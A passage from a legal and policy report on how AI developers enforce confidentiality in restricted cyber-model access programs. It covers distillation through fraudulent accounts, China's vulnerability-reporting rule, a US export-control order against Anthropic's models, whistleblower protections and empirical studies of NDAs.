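Motorola therefore waited more than three years after the verdict for the $56 million, and even then a third party held the money while the appeals continued. Motorola was still pursuing the damages when the appeals court ruled, seven years and four months after the lawsuit began.

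The American judge imposed the sales ban of April 2024 to punish Hytera for continuing a case in Shenzhen after she had ordered it to stop. Hytera had asked the court there to declare that its newer radios didn't infringe Motorola's rights. The judge could put pressure on Hytera because it sold radios in the United States and to customers who cared what American courts did. A company with no business outside China would have had less reason to obey.

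Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to a related criminal charge of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Motorola had strong evidence and a large legal budget, and its competitor Hytera wanted to keep selling abroad. A developer suing an obscure foreign consultancy over a leaked exploit would have a smaller claim and probably less leverage.

### Copying through fraudulent accounts

Few AI developers seem to think it is worth trying to enforce their terms abroad. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of copying Claude by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms prohibited this use, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts,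 including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

Anthropic was confident it knew who was responsible. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while it was still going on, and saw the lab redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

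The company responded with better detection, warnings to other labs and cloud providers, and stricter identity checks, but did not mention a lawsuit in its announcement. In June it made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the company made the complaint in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. No lawsuit for breach of terms against any of the four companies is publicly known.

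The accusations remain disputed. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), published by China's state-run Global Times, the AI researcher Tian Feng called them an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper. A lawsuit would have forced Anthropic to prove its claims, and perhaps to explain to the companies it was monitoring how it detected them.

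A contract claim would also have had to establish who was a party to the contract. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that this is hard when there are layers of accounts and intermediaries. Anthropic found that the labs often bought access from proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The formal customer might be an invented person whose account a reseller used to sell access to a lab.

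Other legal claims also have weaknesses. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that a trade secret claim would very likely fail because a distiller collects answers that any account holder could get. (Answers from a model open only to vetted users would be somewhat easier to call secret.) He thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more promising. Breaking a website's terms generally doesn't violate the act, but using false identities to get back in after a ban might.

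Banning users was also a weak penalty here, because a new account replaced each one that Anthropic banned. It should work better in a vetted program, where a banned user would need a new organization, a new identity document and a plausible reason for wanting the model. Vetting would not always prevent this, though, since Anthropic said that distillers had often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting its security research programs and its educational and startup accounts.

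Public accusation doesn't seem to have ended the problem. In September, Anthropic alleged that Chinese labs had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their customers' prompts to Claude and present the answers as their own, though some of that activity may have predated the February announcement, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

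### China's 48-hour rule

A foreign company's government may also require it to disclose information. Since September 1, 2021, Chinese rules have required providers of hardware and software to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The report must identify the product and version, and describe the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how widespread its effects could be. The rules don't require a working exploit, but a good technical description makes one easier to write.

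Suppose a Glasswing member uses Mythos to find a flaw in a Chinese company's router. It tells the company on Monday morning, under an NDA that requires 30 days of silence while the company prepares a patch. The company must still report the flaw to the ministry by Wednesday morning, because a private contract can't override a legal duty and the ministry isn't a party to the NDA.

The company could still owe damages in theory. American contract law sometimes excuses a party when a foreign government's order prevents it from keeping a promise, but a company that signed in 2026 would have difficulty arguing that it didn't foresee a 2021 rule. A California arbitrator might therefore hold it liable. However, a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an award that punished a company for obeying Chinese law, and the ministry would have the report whether or not the company paid.

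FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, describes the duty as covering researchers as well as companies, but the rule itself only encourages people who find flaws in other companies' products to report them to the ministry. FDD adds that many Chinese companies reportedly also volunteer flaws, in return for financial benefits, to a database run by a group under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. An NDA could forbid these voluntary reports, but a developer would have little chance of learning about them.

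The rules also prohibit sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's provider. A Chinese researcher who used an American model to analyze a flaw in a Chinese router could arguably break this rule by sending the details to the model developer's servers.

OpenAI and Anthropic can encounter the problem even without customers in China. The reporting duty applies to providers operating in China, which can include the local subsidiaries of foreign companies. A vetted user who wants a flaw patched has to tell the product's maker, which may be one of those providers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a reporting deadline of only 24 hours, but it covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the reports contain less that attackers don't already know.

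A developer can respond by controlling what it sends and when. In 2025, Microsoft limited the technical details it gives partners in countries with mandatory disclosure laws, which oblige companies to report vulnerabilities to their government. A contract could support this by requiring vetted users to ask before sharing a finding with anyone subject to such a law. However, delay leaves the router's owners exposed until its maker can fix the flaw.

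### Government customers

Many government customers can't lawfully give the indemnity that OpenAI asks of vetted users. The US Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, and officials can't be sure that their agency's budget would cover an uncapped indemnity. Those who knowingly and willfully violate the act risk up to two years in prison. Standard language in federal contracts also makes such an indemnity unenforceable when it appears in a software license or in terms that an employee accepted with a click.

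The US Supreme Court relied partly on this act in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Two companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military wanted the government to reimburse them for the cost of veterans' lawsuits. The court found no implied promise to do so, noting that the act would have barred the contracting officer from promising open-ended reimbursement.

Sovereign immunity is a separate obstacle because nobody can sue a government without its consent, though many governments have given it for commercial contracts. The United States generally allows contract claims against it for money in a specialized court, but that court usually can't issue an injunction in a contract dispute. American law also lets companies sue foreign governments over commercial dealings but protects much of those governments' property from seizure, so a developer could win a judgment against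 a foreign ministry and be unable to collect it.

This is why OpenAI exempts such government entities from the indemnity. If an outsider used an exempt agency's key to hack a hospital, the indemnity clause would not require the agency to cover OpenAI's settlement with the hospital. OpenAI could still try to recover its own losses as ordinary damages for breach of contract.

The agency still has to follow the addendum's other clauses, and OpenAI can still suspend it. The government version of the program also limits approved users to defensive work that supports an approved government mission or protects infrastructure that the government has validated. They may not use the models for offensive operations or resell access. Contractors may join only to do that defensive work. A contractor that signs up in its own name is a private company, so it would normally owe the full indemnity even when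 working for an agency that would owe none.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off foreign users without relying on any contract. Anthropic had just released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was open to the public with strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing participants (Uren, 2026, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*).

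On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

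The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, not a leak by a vetted user. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

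The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach about $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also take away a company's right to export.

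It is doubtful that the act gave Commerce this power over Anthropic's models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule the letter cited covers military intelligence users from particular countries, yet the order applied to all foreign nationals. The harder question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the weights stay on the developer's computers when a user in Munich sends a prompt and receives an answer.

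For foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had "released" controlled technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release, and that it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but its rules don't treat giving someone a finished program as a release, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it.

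Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order more plausible as a restriction on foreign employees who handle the model weights than as a ban on all remote use. The weights themselves fit the export control rules well. Commerce could also argue that particular answers are controlled technology if they help someone carry out cyberattacks. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

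No court settled the matter before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government on June 23, relying partly on a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that in late June Commerce exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees.

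Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the order, and no penalty was reported. The promise to report malicious activity could matter to vetted users because evidence of a serious leak may now reach the government even if Anthropic never brings a claim.

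### Public and contractual penalties

How quickly a company complies with a demand depends heavily on whether the authority making it can act against the company's people, property and business. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, although it disagreed with the order and legal scholars doubted its basis. The company and its executives were in the United States, and defying the order would have risked prosecution. Hytera, by contrast, resisted paying for years after a jury found against it.

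| Sanction | Who imposes it | Does it need a foreign court? | Main weakness abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages from a US court | A judge or jury, after the developer sues | Yes, if the customer's assets are abroad | The foreign court may refuse |
| Arbitration award | An arbitrator, after the developer brings a claim | Yes, but courts have few grounds to refuse | It binds only those who agreed to arbitrate |
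| Exclusion | The developer | No | The user may return under another name or switch models |
| Export control penalties | The US government | Often not, if the target is in the US or needs American goods | The government's priorities may differ from the developer's |

Governments can also put pressure on companies whose assets they can't seize. The United States can add a foreign company to its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American goods and technology to it. A chipmaker that depends on American equipment may fear this more than a $1 million award. A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would allow sanctions over distillation. Sokhansanj, however, expects sanctions to be better at punishing labs than at stopping them.

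A developer can decide for itself whether to exclude a customer or bring a claim, but only the government can prosecute or impose export controls, so the developer can't count on those measures when it drafts a contract. Officials may ignore a leak that erases the developer's lead over a competitor, or respond so broadly that they harm the developer more than the leaker.

The June order had that second problem, because it cut off foreign engineers at vetted organizations who had followed every rule. A contractual claim would at least have had to identify a customer that broke its promises. American defenders also lost access. Within three days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. The signatories argued that the restrictions would make it harder to find and fix software flaws, and that rival models, including a Chinese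 one, had similar abilities, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026).

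## When may a vetted user lawfully break confidentiality?

An engineer at a vetted company who suspects a crime can usually report it to a US government agency, even if a confidentiality clause forbids it. The law offers much less protection to a company that wants to warn other companies about a software flaw, or to an employee who takes documents to a newspaper. A public dispute over warnings between companies began in the first weeks of Project Glasswing.

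### The Glasswing terms

In spring 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the NDA that Glasswing partners had to sign. He understood that it prevented them from telling any other organization about the critical vulnerabilities they found with Mythos. He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos, for example, should be able to tell smaller organizations with similar software what the model had exposed, so that they could secure their systems too. He accepted that someone should vet the recipients, and he asked OpenAI and other developers to allow the same kind of sharing. His office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) includes the full letter.

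Anthropic replied that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA", according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). Partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. Anthropic had put it into the agreements they signed. The disagreement over the name matters little, because a confidentiality clause in a longer contract is as binding as a separate NDA.

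The agreements aren't public, so it is harder to tell how much they prohibited. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* described partners as passing findings to Anthropic rather than to other defenders, but gave no source. Anthropic's April launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able", so Anthropic seems to have expected some sharing inside the program. Gottheimer's complaint, however, was about organizations outside it.

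In the week before May 18, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and could share findings, best practices, tools and code at their own discretion. Babu lists the permitted recipients as security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners must still follow responsible-disclosure norms, which generally means giving a product's maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

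Gottheimer's office credited his letter for the change. But American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* noted that he released the letter on May 18, after Anthropic had told partners about the change. He may have sent it earlier. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to loosen its confidentiality rules, because OpenAI had just launched Daybreak, which Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* called much less secretive from the start. OpenAI had less to revise because its addendum already permits responsible disclosure and its customers own the model's output.

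In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the top tier of its expanded Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, every tier permits coordinated disclosure, which means working with a product's maker on when to publish a flaw. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Secrecy or a warning

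The best argument for secrecy is that people find flaws much faster than they fix them. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them. Anthropic was probably missing some patches, because projects don't always announce them, and many of the reports were recent. But a large backlog remained on November 2, when Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Publicly describing an unpatched flaw could give attackers a way in before users have a fix to install.

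Partners also had their own software to protect. Within a month, most had each found hundreds of serious flaws in it. A list of those flaws would be extremely useful to a criminal, and reports of them might also reveal proprietary code.

The argument for sharing news of a flaw is that many organizations run the same software. A small hospital can't rewrite its infusion pumps' software, but it can take the pumps off the network for a week if somebody warns it. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, so smaller banks depended on it for news of flaws in systems they shared. Keeping a flaw secret also doesn't stop an attacker who has found it independently, and independent discovery becomes more likely as other developers build models like Mythos.

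The security expert Bruce Schneier also objected to the secrecy, because outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for its figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found something "fishy" in those figures and called the company's refusal to release details a big problem. Publishing the details after a patch would meet much of this objection, but it wouldn't help a hospital that is vulnerable today.

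Whether a warning does more good than harm depends largely on how many people receive it and how much it reveals. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, as with access to the model itself. But the hospitals don't need a working exploit. They can act on a message like "Turn off remote access to this pump until Thursday." An attacker who saw it would know roughly where to look but would still have most of the work to do. A partner can send that message widely and give the technical details only to the manufacturer.

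The revised terms allow this, so they were probably an improvement. But they don't remove the unfairness that critics complained about in The Next Web's report, because about fifty organizations still learned of flaws first and then chose whom to tell.

### Reports that a contract can't forbid

A vetted organization that wants to share a finding mostly has to rely on exceptions in its contract. It could argue that enforcing the contract would violate public policy, but few companies would want to bet on that. Individuals have more specific protection when they report lawbreaking. Four laws and one bill are most relevant to AI access programs:

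| Law | Does it protect a customer's employee? | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes, like any other individual | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, like any other individual | The SEC |
| California's SB 53 | No, only certain employees of the developer | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and some people inside the company |
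| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if they learned of the breach through work | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably, against retaliation by their own employer | Federal authorities, Congress, and some people inside the company |

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, individuals are immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If an engineer at a vetted bank discovers that a colleague is using a restricted model to break into a competitor's network, she can give the FBI the logs, even if they reveal the developer's trade secrets. The immunity doesn't cover posting the logs online or sending them to a reporter.

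The act mentions trade secret claims but not claims for breach of contract. A developer could therefore still try to sue the bank, or the engineer herself if she had signed an agreement with the developer. A court would probably refuse on public policy grounds to award damages for a confidential report of a crime, though the engineer would have to pay a lawyer to make that argument.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, goes further and punishes companies for the wording of their agreements. Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, "No person may take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation, and threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding.

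The rule protects customers as well as employees. SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) describes agreements that the bank's securities business gave to retail clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but barred them from contacting it themselves. The company paid the $18 million without admitting or denying the findings. The law firm Carlton Fields concluded in *SEC Penalizes Anti-Whistleblower Provision in Customer Settlement Agreements* that companies now have to worry about their agreements with all sorts of third parties. Those would include an AI developer's agreements with vetted users.

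A company can break the rule without enforcing the clause. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over separation agreements that about 148 departing employees had signed. Under the agreements, employees could talk to the SEC but gave up any whistleblower award. Ervine (2026), in *SEC Enforcement*, noted that nothing indicated Foot Locker had tried to enforce the waiver or that the waiver had stopped anyone from reporting.

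This rule covers only reports of possible securities law violations. It would protect a customer's engineer who told the SEC that a developer was misleading investors about who could use its restricted models, but not one who reported an ordinary software flaw.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals specifically with advanced AI but does not protect the staff of a developer's customers. It prohibits developers of frontier models from using contracts to silence employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A security engineer at a Californian bank would have to rely on section 1102.5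 of the Labor Code, an older state law that prohibits employers from silencing or punishing staff who report suspected violations to the government.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is broader. It protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work, in certain fields that include data protection and network security. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The breach can be at another organization they deal with through work. An engineer in Munich could report a US developer that had illegally exposed customers' personal data. She wouldn't be liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She could go public if the authorities failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believed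 that the public was in imminent danger.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. The bill would prohibit employers from retaliating against people who report AI-related violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Because it covers the use of AI as well as its development, it would probably protect an engineer whose employer is only a customer. It would also stop employers from making staff waive these rights in a contract.

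None of this helps much with Gottheimer's hospital. Most software flaws are mistakes, not violations of law, and another hospital isn't an authority. An engineer who warned a friend at a smaller hospital would usually have no whistleblower protection, even if her warning did far more good than a report to the SEC.

### When a newspaper publishes the leak

A newspaper that receives a developer's confidential documents usually hasn't signed a nondisclosure agreement, so the developer would need a claim other than breach of contract. The First Amendment to the US Constitution defeats many such claims.

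The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During pay negotiations, someone illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, in which one of them talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. The recording reached a radio host, Frederick Vopper, who played it on his show. The union officials sued under laws that prohibited disclosing illegally intercepted calls.

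The US Supreme Court ruled for Vopper by six votes to three. He had taken no part in the recording, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a matter of public interest. The court held that "a stranger's illegal conduct" didn't remove the constitutional protection for publishing the conversation. A newspaper that receives an unsolicited document about who has access to Mythos, or about safety failures at a developer, has a similarly strong defense.

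The court left open whether the same protection would apply to trade secrets, and two of the six justices in the majority emphasized that they considered the decision narrow. A newspaper that printed a working exploit for an unpatched flaw would be in a much weaker position than one that only reported that the flaw existed. A reporter who used a stolen password to try the model would be taking part in the unlawful access, whereas Vopper had no part in the illegal interception.

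Journalists can also lose this defense by making a promise of their own. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't excuse them from liability under ordinary state law. A reporter who joins a testing program and accepts its terms is therefore in roughly the same position as any other user. English law gives the press less protection in general, since a duty of confidence can bind a newspaper that knows its information is confidential, unless the public interest justifies publication.

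Publication also makes it harder to find the source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple tried to make two websites' publishers and an email provider reveal who had told the sites about an unreleased audio device. A California appeals court blocked these attempts, partly because state law protects journalists' sources. Apple could still have sued the leaker, but first had to identify them from its own evidence. An AI developer in California would have the same problem, and would have even less evidence if the source worked for a customer and the relevant emails were on the customer's servers.

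### What a narrower clause would say

A clause that prohibits every disclosure prohibits warning a hospital as strictly as selling an exploit. A developer almost certainly couldn't win damages over an engineer's report to the FBI, and would look terrible if it sued a hospital for warning another one. Once users realize this, they may take the rest of the clause less seriously. They may also hide harmless breaches, which would make them less willing to contact the developer when something serious happens.

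Confidentiality terms may also keep people silent when they could lawfully speak. Experiments suggest that people often obey terms that no court would enforce, and a cautious company lawyer who can't tell what a clause permits will usually advise silence. Glasswing offers a little evidence of this. On the day the new rules became public, Cloudflare's chief security officer published an account of what his company had learned from Mythos. The old terms may have held him back, or the post may not have been ready sooner. Meanwhile, the group that got into Mythos through a contractor's environment had used the model for two weeks.

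The main drawback of a broad clause is therefore probably the loss of useful warnings from careful people. Such a clause may also weaken deterrence, but nobody has measured that effect in an AI access program.

A confidentiality clause can also be void because it is too broad. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a former employee from working in his field. A developer that asked individual engineers to keep secret everything they learned about AI-assisted hacking could find its clause void for the same reason.

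A narrower clause would first list what is secret. Credentials and working exploits for unpatched flaws clearly belong on the list, along with technical details that would let someone write such an exploit. Unreleased facts about the model could stay secret until a stated date. A partner's membership in the program could stay secret if that partner wishes, since the partners were the ones who feared becoming targets. Likewise, if a partner such as JPMorganChase asks for confidentiality about flaws in its own products, the clause needs to bind Anthropic and the other partners but need not stop that partner from discussing them.

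The secrecy should also expire. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives usable deadlines, although it covers only flaws found by Anthropic, not its partners. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, the company aims to share details with defenders after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it isn't, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. For earlier reports, the deadline is 90 days. The company generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. A contract with dates like these is easier to follow and enforce than one that refers only to "responsible-disclosure norms".

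The confidentiality clause should allow some disclosures from the first day. A user needs to be able to tell the product's maker about a flaw, although in some countries the maker must then tell its government. The user should also be free to tell affected organizations how to protect themselves, if the warning leaves out the exploit. The clause should state that individuals can report suspected violations to any authority without asking or informing the developer, and can keep any award they receive.

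This would leave some arguments unresolved. A warning detailed enough to convince a skeptical hospital might also be detailed enough to help an attacker, and the user would have to judge that quickly. The developer would also lose protection for any secret it forgot to list. But if the developer sued over a published exploit, the user could no longer argue in its defense that the same clause prohibited warning a hospital.

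## Do confidentiality terms change behavior when nobody sues?

Confidentiality terms keep some people quiet even when no company sues. Researchers find it hard to say how many, because they have rarely been able to compare people who signed an NDA with similar people who didn't. Instead, they have studied what workers disclose after a law weakens NDAs, how workers treat clauses that no court would enforce, and whether fixed penalties improve behavior. In these studies, people's beliefs about a contract often affect their behavior more than its legal force does. In research on crime, the chance of getting caught usually deters people more than the size of the penalty.

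### What workers disclosed after NDAs weakened

The MeToo movement revealed that employers had used NDAs to hide sexual harassment. In 2019, California and New Jersey barred employers from using NDAs to conceal certain unlawful conduct at work, and Illinois did the same in 2020. The laws left trade secrets protected. If NDAs had been keeping workers quiet about bad treatment, workers in those states should have become more critical of their employers.

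Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, looked for this change on Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. Their main estimate used about 3.65 million reviews written between 2015 and mid-2021. The three states had also passed other laws against harassment, which could have affected reviews too, so the researchers also compared industries within each state. About 70% of workers in finance had an NDA, compared with 41% in construction, so a law that weakened NDAs should have changed reviews in finance more than in construction.

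They estimated that the laws would lower the average rating by 0.27 stars more in an industry where everyone had an NDA than in one where nobody did. At the typical coverage of 60%, the fall is about 0.16 stars (0.27 × 0.6), or roughly 5% of the average rating. The "cons" section of reviews grew by about 8%, while the "pros" section stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they feared retaliation less. The final version of the study has slightly larger figures. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports a fall in ratings of about 6% and a 24% rise in mentions of harassment.

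The rise in mentions of harassment is small in absolute terms. In the 2022 draft, only 1.9% of reviews used words related to harassment, so a 22% increase amounts to about four more reviews in every thousand. But Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, and an NDA probably has a stronger effect on people who speak under their own names. The researchers also measured NDAs by industry and couldn't tell which reviewers had signed one. They attributed 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed.

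*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examined the same laws' effect on journalism. After the laws took effect, the business press published more articles about companies headquartered in the three states than about companies elsewhere. The articles became more negative, and more of them cited employees as sources. Financial news didn't increase, which is consistent with the laws covering only misconduct.

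The increase came from companies with many employees. Holstead and colleagues suggest that a large company has more trouble working out who talked, so its employees feel safer. This would fit the idea that the chance of being identified matters a lot. But large companies also have more potential sources for a journalist to call, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Both studies provide good evidence that NDAs suppress some speech, but that speech was mostly about mistreatment and lawbreaking, which the public has an interest in hearing about. Neither study measured whether passwords or technical secrets leaked. The same fear may well deter such leaks too, but someone who wants to expose a harasser has a different motive from someone who wants to show a friend a restricted model.

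### Obeying a clause that no court would enforce

A noncompete is a clause that forbids a worker from joining a competitor, usually for some period after leaving a job. Some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce noncompetes, but employers there use them anyway. Researchers can therefore study whether a contract affects people even when courts generally won't enforce it.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers. Whether or not their state enforced the clause, workers with noncompetes changed employers less often and were more likely to move to a company that didn't compete with their old one. They searched for jobs and received offers much like other workers, and the difference seemed to arise when they decided whether to accept.

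In an earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), 41.4% of workers who had turned down a competitor's offer said their noncompete was a factor. Among workers whose employer didn't know about the offer, those who were certain that the employer would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were 54 percentage points more likely to say so. Knowing that the employer had sued a former employee was associated with a 16-point increase. The state's actual law made almost no difference.

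Employers that found out about a competitor's offer reminded the worker of the noncompete about 40% of the time. Reminded workers were 39 percentage points more likely to cite the clause as a reason for declining the offer. The reminder may not have caused all of this increase, since employers that send one may also be more likely to sue. About two-thirds of people who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected their decisions about changing jobs.

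About 70% of employees in states that don't enforce noncompetes believed that their state did, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell. The study under review, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024), also included an experiment that told workers whether their own clause was enforceable. The information changed their beliefs and what they expected to do, but some still took an unenforceable noncompete into account. They may have distrusted the information, wanted to avoid a dispute, or felt bound by a promise.

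An engineer at a vetted company might make a similar mistake and believe that OpenAI could sue her personally for an unlimited sum, although only her employer accepted the addendum. That belief would help the developer, but a developer can't rely on it indefinitely. The survey suggests that people learn from lawsuits they have heard about, and no developer is publicly known to have sued over a leaked AI model.

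Evidence from noncompetes probably also overstates how well NDAs work. A worker who joins a competitor will eventually update an online profile, which the old employer can read. Starr and colleagues note that NDAs are harder to enforce because the breach happens inside the other company. Someone who would never risk taking a job that a noncompete forbids might still describe a model to a friend.

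### An experiment with secrets to leak

In the experiment closest to an AI access program, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, worked with two investment firms that had used freelance recruiters. Firm A offered about 14,000 recruiters up to an hour's paid work reviewing confidential résumés. Every contract contained an NDA. The researchers randomized whether the contract also contained a noncompete, and whether that clause appeared prominently on the first page or less visibly on page seven.

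About four weeks after a recruiter finished working for Firm A, a competitor, Firm B, offered the recruiter paid work finding candidates for a similar job. The easiest way was to hand over Firm A's résumés. The researchers had slightly altered the wording of those résumés so they could tell a leaked copy from a résumé the recruiter had found independently. Firm A had agreed not to sue anyone or try to identify who broke the rules.

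About 4% of the recruiters who completed Firm A's task leaked a résumé. Experts had forecast much more leaking. Removing the noncompete but keeping the NDA didn't measurably increase leaking.

Higher pay made recruiters more likely to leak. Firm B randomly offered them either $27 or $62 an hour. Before Firm A reminded recruiters of their obligations, each extra dollar raised the share who leaked by about 0.11 percentage points, or nearly four points over the $35 difference. That effect is large, since only about 3% of recruiters leaked in that period.

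The experiment also recorded how long people spent on each page of the contract. When page seven held the less visible noncompete or none, a third of the people who opened the contract skipped the page, and the median reader spent about two seconds on it, even though they were recruiters, who should know more about employment contracts than most people. Before the reminder, the noncompete had no detectable effect on whether they worked for Firm B. Afterward, recruiters whose offer had included one were 36% to 52% less likely to work there than the others. But everyone had an NDA and received a reminder, so the experiment can't show whether reminders reduce leaks.

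The study also can't show that the NDA kept leaking low, because every group worked under one. Cowgill and colleagues' suggestion that NDAs alone can prevent such leaks therefore goes further than the design allows. Some recruiters may not have leaked because they were honest, and others because they forgot the files or thought the candidates unsuitable.

A 4% rate would be alarming in an AI program, since it would mean 120 leakers among 3,000 users. Most vetted users will never receive an offer like Firm B's, so the average rate should be much lower. But a criminal group or intelligence service could make such an offer to a few chosen users and pay far more than $62 an hour.

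### When a penalty looks like a price

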